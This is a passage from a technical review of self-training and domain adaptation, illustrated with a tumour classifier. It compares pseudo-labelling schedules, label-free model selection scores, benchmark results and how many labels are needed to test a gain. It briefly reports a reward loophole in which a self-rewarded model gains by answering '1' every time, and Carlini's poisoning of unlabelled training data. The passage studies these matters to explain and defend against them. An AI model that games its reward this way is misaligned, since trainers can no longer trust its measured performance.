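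Fixed labels close that loophole, because answering "1" every time then earns a reward only on problems whose stored answer is 1. When Shafayat and colleagues collected the original model's majority answers once and trained on those throughout, training stayed stable and performance was comparable. A labelled set of 1% of the problems was also enough to show when to stop training. Alternatively, training only on the third of the problems with the clearest majorities avoided collapse for three full passes.

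The same reasoning applies to the tumour classifier. If its stored pseudo-labels are 85% "normal", a student that always predicts "normal" still has a large loss on the other 15%, so training does not push it towards complete collapse. It can still learn every stored wrong label. This supports the WILDS team's suspicion that continuous updating is risky, though with a different kind of model and training. FixMatch, the method they had in mind, also has true source labels in every batch, which discourage a constant prediction.

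Updating pseudo-labels during adaptation can bring a larger gain than keeping them fixed. Rusak's team compared update schedules for robust pseudo-labels on the tuning corruptions of ImageNet-C. Fixed labels lowered the mean corruption error from 69.5 to 54.0. Updating them after each pass lowered it to 49.7, and updating them at every step lowered it to 49.2. Fixed labels therefore achieved about three quarters of the improvement that updating at every step did. Updated labels can get better as the network does, but the team also found that both entropy minimisation and robust pseudo-labelling collapsed if adaptation went on for too many passes.

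### Tampering with unlabelled data

Another risk of using unlabelled data from open sources is that outsiders can add to them. Carlini (2021), in *Poisoning the Unlabeled Dataset of Semi-Supervised Learning*, found that tampering with 0.1% of the unlabelled examples could make a model misclassify chosen images, and that more accurate methods were more vulnerable. Checking every example by hand would defeat the purpose of using unlabelled data, and existing defences suited the problem poorly. Carlini therefore tested two new defences that find and remove suspicious examples, one by monitoring how training progresses, and they reduced the risk but did not eliminate it.

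## Choosing settings without target labels

A hospital that wants to adapt its tumour classifier with FixMatch has to choose a confidence threshold, a weight for the unlabelled loss and a stopping point for training. These choices can matter as much as the choice of method. AdaMatch, for example, lost about 5 points on DomainNet when training ran four times as long. Without labels for its own data, the hospital cannot tell which settings work best or whether adaptation has made the classifier worse.

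### When source accuracy picks the worse model

The easiest option is to keep the model with the highest accuracy on held-out source data. In a hypothetical example, 90% of source patches have a pale stain and 10% a dark one, while at the new hospital 20% are pale and 80% dark. Training with two thresholds gives models A and B.

| Model | Accuracy on pale patches | Accuracy on dark patches | Source accuracy | Target accuracy |
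|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source-only | 95% | 68% | 92.3% | 73.4% |
| A | 96% | 60% | 92.4% | 67.2% |
| B | 93% | 80% | 91.7% | 82.6% |

A is 0.7 points better on the source, but B is 15.4 points better at the new hospital. Choosing by source accuracy selects A, which loses 6.2 points, when B would have gained 9.2. More source labels wouldn't help, since they would only make the estimate of A's 0.7-point lead more precise.

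WILDS instead tuned on labelled data from a third distribution. If another hospital had equal numbers of pale and dark patches, A would score 78.0% there and B 86.5%, so B would be chosen. But if only 5% of its patches were dark, A would still score higher. The method therefore works only if the extra hospital differs from the source in roughly the same way as the target does.

In RLSbench, Garg and colleagues tuned the source-only classifier's learning rate and regularisation on held-out source data and used those values for every method. They took the method-specific settings from the original papers. Within each run, they kept the model with the best source accuracy, then compared it with the one they would have kept using target labels to measure how much performance was lost by stopping on source accuracy.

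Stopping training by target accuracy gave about 2 points more on images and online comments, and about 8 more on tabular data. The difference grew with larger changes in class proportions on images and tabular data. On online comments, it nearly vanished with the corrections for class proportions.

Using target labels instead of source labels to decide when to stop training raised accuracy with all methods. If the source-only classifier improves as much as the adapted one, the gain from adaptation stays the same. But if researchers use target labels to stop a new method and source labels to stop the baseline, they add about 2 points to the new method's apparent gain on images, which is more than twice Noisy Student's average gain in RLSbench.

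Tuning with target labels breaks the rules of unsupervised domain adaptation but is common. *Diffusion-Driven Progressive Target Manipulation for Source-Free Domain Adaptation* (2025) chose its settings without target labels, but had to compare its results with those of methods that reported their best accuracy as measured with those labels.

### Scores that need no target labels

Researchers have proposed many ways to rank models using unlabelled target data.

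- Prediction entropy favours the model with the most confident target predictions, so a collapsed classifier gets the best possible score.
- Soft neighbourhood density, which Saito, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Tune it the Right Way*, proposed after finding that earlier criteria worked poorly, favours models that give each target example many close neighbours. The idea is that a good classifier puts examples of the same class near each other. If a patch is equally similar to 100 others and unlike the rest, the entropy of its similarities is $\ln 100\approx4.6$. With only two such neighbours, it is 0.7. Collapse defeats this score as well, because identical predictions make every patch a neighbour of every other.
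- Importance weighting measures source accuracy but gives more weight to source examples that resemble target ones. In the example above, each dark patch gets a weight of $0.8/0.1=8$ and each pale one $0.2/0.9\approx0.22$. The weighted accuracies are 67.2% for A and 82.6% for B, which leads to the right choice. This works only if the models' accuracy on each kind of patch is the same at both hospitals and the source has some dark patches. You, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Accurate Model Selection in Deep Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, apply the same idea to a network's features and reduce the variance of the estimate. Their method is called deep embedded validation.
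- Circular validation adapts a model from source to target, then adapts back using the predicted target labels, and measures how many of the true source labels it recovers. Like the check in Cycle Self-Training, it can miss errors caused by a spurious feature that works in both directions. It also requires a second round of training. *Three New Validators and a Large-Scale Benchmark Ranking for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2022) compared 35 variants of label-free scores but left out a similar method, because researchers usually apply it to whole training runs and not to each saved model. That makes it impractical for choosing when to stop.

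Another approach compares each model's predictions with the consensus of many models. Xiong, Gallée and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Practical Algorithm Selection for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation in Medical Imaging*, use several label-free scores to shortlist models from each adaptation algorithm, then combine the shortlisted models' predictions to form the consensus. On seven shifts between brain-scan or chest X-ray datasets, this method led to better choices than using any single score. But if most of the candidates mistake darkly stained normal tissue for tumour, the method will favour models that make the same mistake.

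### What remained of the gains in SKADA-Bench

In *SKADA-Bench*, Lalou, Gnassounou and colleagues (2024) tested how much of the gain from adaptation remains when the settings are chosen without target labels. They used 51 source-target pairs from eight real datasets of images, text, tabular records and brain signals. For each pair, they set aside a fifth of the data for the final test and split the rest again to compare settings. They then retrained with the chosen settings and measured target accuracy on the test data. For comparison, they repeated the selection with target labels.

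SKADA-Bench tests 20 "shallow" methods, which work on fixed features. Most of them reweight source examples, map source features onto target features, or look for a subspace in which the two distributions match. It also tests seven deep methods, on four of the datasets, which train the network itself, mostly to make source and target features similar. The benchmark doesn't include FixMatch or Noisy Student. One shallow method, DASVM, trains on pseudo-labels, but the benchmark tried only one setting for it, so there was nothing to choose. The results are therefore evidence about tuning adaptation methods in general.

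Circular validation had the highest correlation with target accuracy (0.71), followed by importance weighting (0.56). The correlations for prediction entropy, soft neighbourhood density and deep embedded validation were 0.06 or less. The 0.71 is of limited use to a hospital choosing a model, because it was calculated across easy and hard datasets together, and the hospital has to rank models on a single dataset. Models with a circular validation score close to 1 had target accuracies from 50% to 100%.

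The gains below are calculated from the published scores and averaged over the three image datasets on which the team ran the deep methods. The team did not use circular validation here because it would have meant training each network twice.

| Deep method | Gain, settings chosen without target labels | Gain, settings chosen with target labels |
|---|---|---|
| MCC | 7.3 | 7.0 |
| DeepJDOT | 4.7 | 6.3 |
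| DeepCORAL | 3.0 | 6.0 |
| DANN | 2.7 | 2.0 |
| SPA | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| MDD | 0.3 | 4.0 |
| DAN | −1.0 | 3.7 |
| Average | 2.7 | 4.4 |

About three fifths of the average gain remained. MCC, which discourages target predictions that are split between classes and is probably the closest of the seven methods to self-training, lost nothing. Each figure comes from a single split of the data, so small differences, such as DANN's better result without target labels, may be noise. On brain signals, the seven methods lost an average of 6.0 points when settings were chosen without target labels and 5.1 when they were chosen with them, so better tuning would hardly have helped.

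The label-free results are still somewhat optimistic, because Lalou and colleagues used target labels to pick, for each method, the score that gave the highest average target accuracy over the real datasets.

Among the shallow methods, LinOT, a simple linear mapping, had the best average rank. It gained 5.6 points across the eight datasets when tuned without target labels and 7.4 when tuned with them, although about half of the 5.6 came from one text dataset. Some of the more complicated methods lost up to 10 points of accuracy when tuned without target labels.

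### Copying settings from a benchmark

Kalluri and colleagues found in UDA-Bench that the best method can depend on the network, so a hospital that skips tuning and copies the top method from a published comparison may not get the best one for its own network. On DomainNet's shift from photographs to clip art, CDAN (called CDANN in RLSbench) did best with three of the newer networks, while MCC did best with a fourth. As on DomainNet, gains were smaller with stronger networks on Office-Home's shift from art to product pictures, where the best relative gain was 18% with ResNet-50 and 8% with Swin.

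Even the source-only baseline depends on the code. Kalluri and colleagues ran the published code for several methods with adaptation switched off, training only on source data. Target accuracy differed considerably between codebases because of details such as extra layers, how test images were cropped, and stronger augmentation in AdaMatch's code. Gains measured with different teams' code may therefore not be comparable.

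Collecting more unlabelled images is unlikely to make up for poor settings. Doubling the labelled source data raised target accuracy by up to 10%, while a similar increase in unlabelled target data typically added less than 1%. Each method kept its default settings throughout, so retuning for each amount of data might have changed these results.

### Predicting accuracy before adaptation

Training every combination of source dataset and pretrained network takes a lot of compute. In *PAS*, Diniz, de Faria Júnior and Ester (2026) propose a score for ranking the combinations before any adaptation.

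1. Run the labelled source images and unlabelled target images through a pretrained network.
2. Average the features of each source class to find its centre.
3. For each target image $i$, measure the cosine distance to the nearest centre, $d_{1i}$, and to the second nearest, $d_{2i}$.
4. Average the relative difference over all $n$ target images:

$$\mathrm{PAS}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{d_{2i}-d_{1i}}{d_{2i}}.$$

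An image at distances of 0.3 and 0.6 from two classes contributes 0.5, while one at 0.50 and 0.55 contributes 0.09 because it is almost midway between them.

Diniz and colleagues compared PAS with the average published accuracy of many adaptation methods on four image benchmarks. The overall correlation was 0.83, but within individual benchmarks it ranged from 0.44 to 0.76, so part of the overall correlation reflects differences in difficulty between benchmarks. The DomainNet results are hard to interpret because a version of the score that used the true target labels correlated much less with accuracy there (0.21) than PAS did (0.53).

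PAS assumes that the nearest class is the correct one, which can be false. With ResNet-50 and source photographs from ImageNet, two targets had nearly the same PAS score, 0.299 and 0.297, but average accuracy after adaptation was 95.9% on one and 77.9% on the other. Many photographs in the harder target show several objects, so an image can lie close to the class of an object that isn't the labelled one. The tumour classifier could fail in a similar way if a pink stain placed healthy tissue close to the centre of the tumour class.

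The test covers only image classification with a single source dataset. It compares PAS with final accuracy, not with the gain over a source-only classifier. A high score may mean that the source-only classifier would already do well and self-training would add little.

### How many target labels would settle it?

A small labelled sample from the new hospital would measure the gain directly. You et al. object that anyone who has target labels could train on them instead, which often gives better results. But labels used for training can no longer provide an independent check, so a few hundred may be more useful for testing, especially when adaptation could lower performance by ten points.

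Both classifiers should label the same patches, because only patches that exactly one of them gets right affect the difference. If these make up a share $d$ of all patches and the true gain is $g$, the number of labels needed is roughly

$$n\approx(1.96+0.84)^2\,\frac{d-g^2}{g^2}.$$

The two constants give an 80% chance of detecting the gain at the usual 5% significance level. Suppose self-training corrects errors on 6% of the patches and introduces errors on another 2%, for a gain of 4 points. Then $d=0.08$ and $g=0.04$, and $n$ is about 385. If it corrects 12% and introduces errors on 8%, the gain is the same but the hospital needs about 970 labels. Testing the classifiers on separate samples would take around 2,000 labels for each classifier if their accuracies were 70% and 74%.

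Large accuracy losses are much easier to detect. With only 100 labelled patches, a loss as large as Pseudo-Label's on Camelyon17 would be about three standard errors from zero if exactly one of the two classifiers were right on a quarter of the patches.

These numbers are for independent patches, so the hospital should draw them from many patients. Several hundred patches from five slides would provide much less information. The hospital should also test the exact network it plans to use, since accuracy on Camelyon17 varies a lot between training runs.

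When there are many settings to choose from, measuring the gain on the same labels used to choose the best one can overstate it. With 200 labels and $d=0.08$, the standard error of the gain is about 2 points. If ten settings had no real effect and their errors were independent, the best would appear to gain about 3 points on average. The hospital can avoid this bias by choosing the setting on one part of the sample and measuring the gain on the rest.

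*Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection* (2025) aims to reduce the number of labels needed to choose a model. It starts from the candidate models' consensus, then collects labels for selected target examples. Because those examples aren't a random sample, the hospital would still need to label some randomly chosen patches to estimate the gain.
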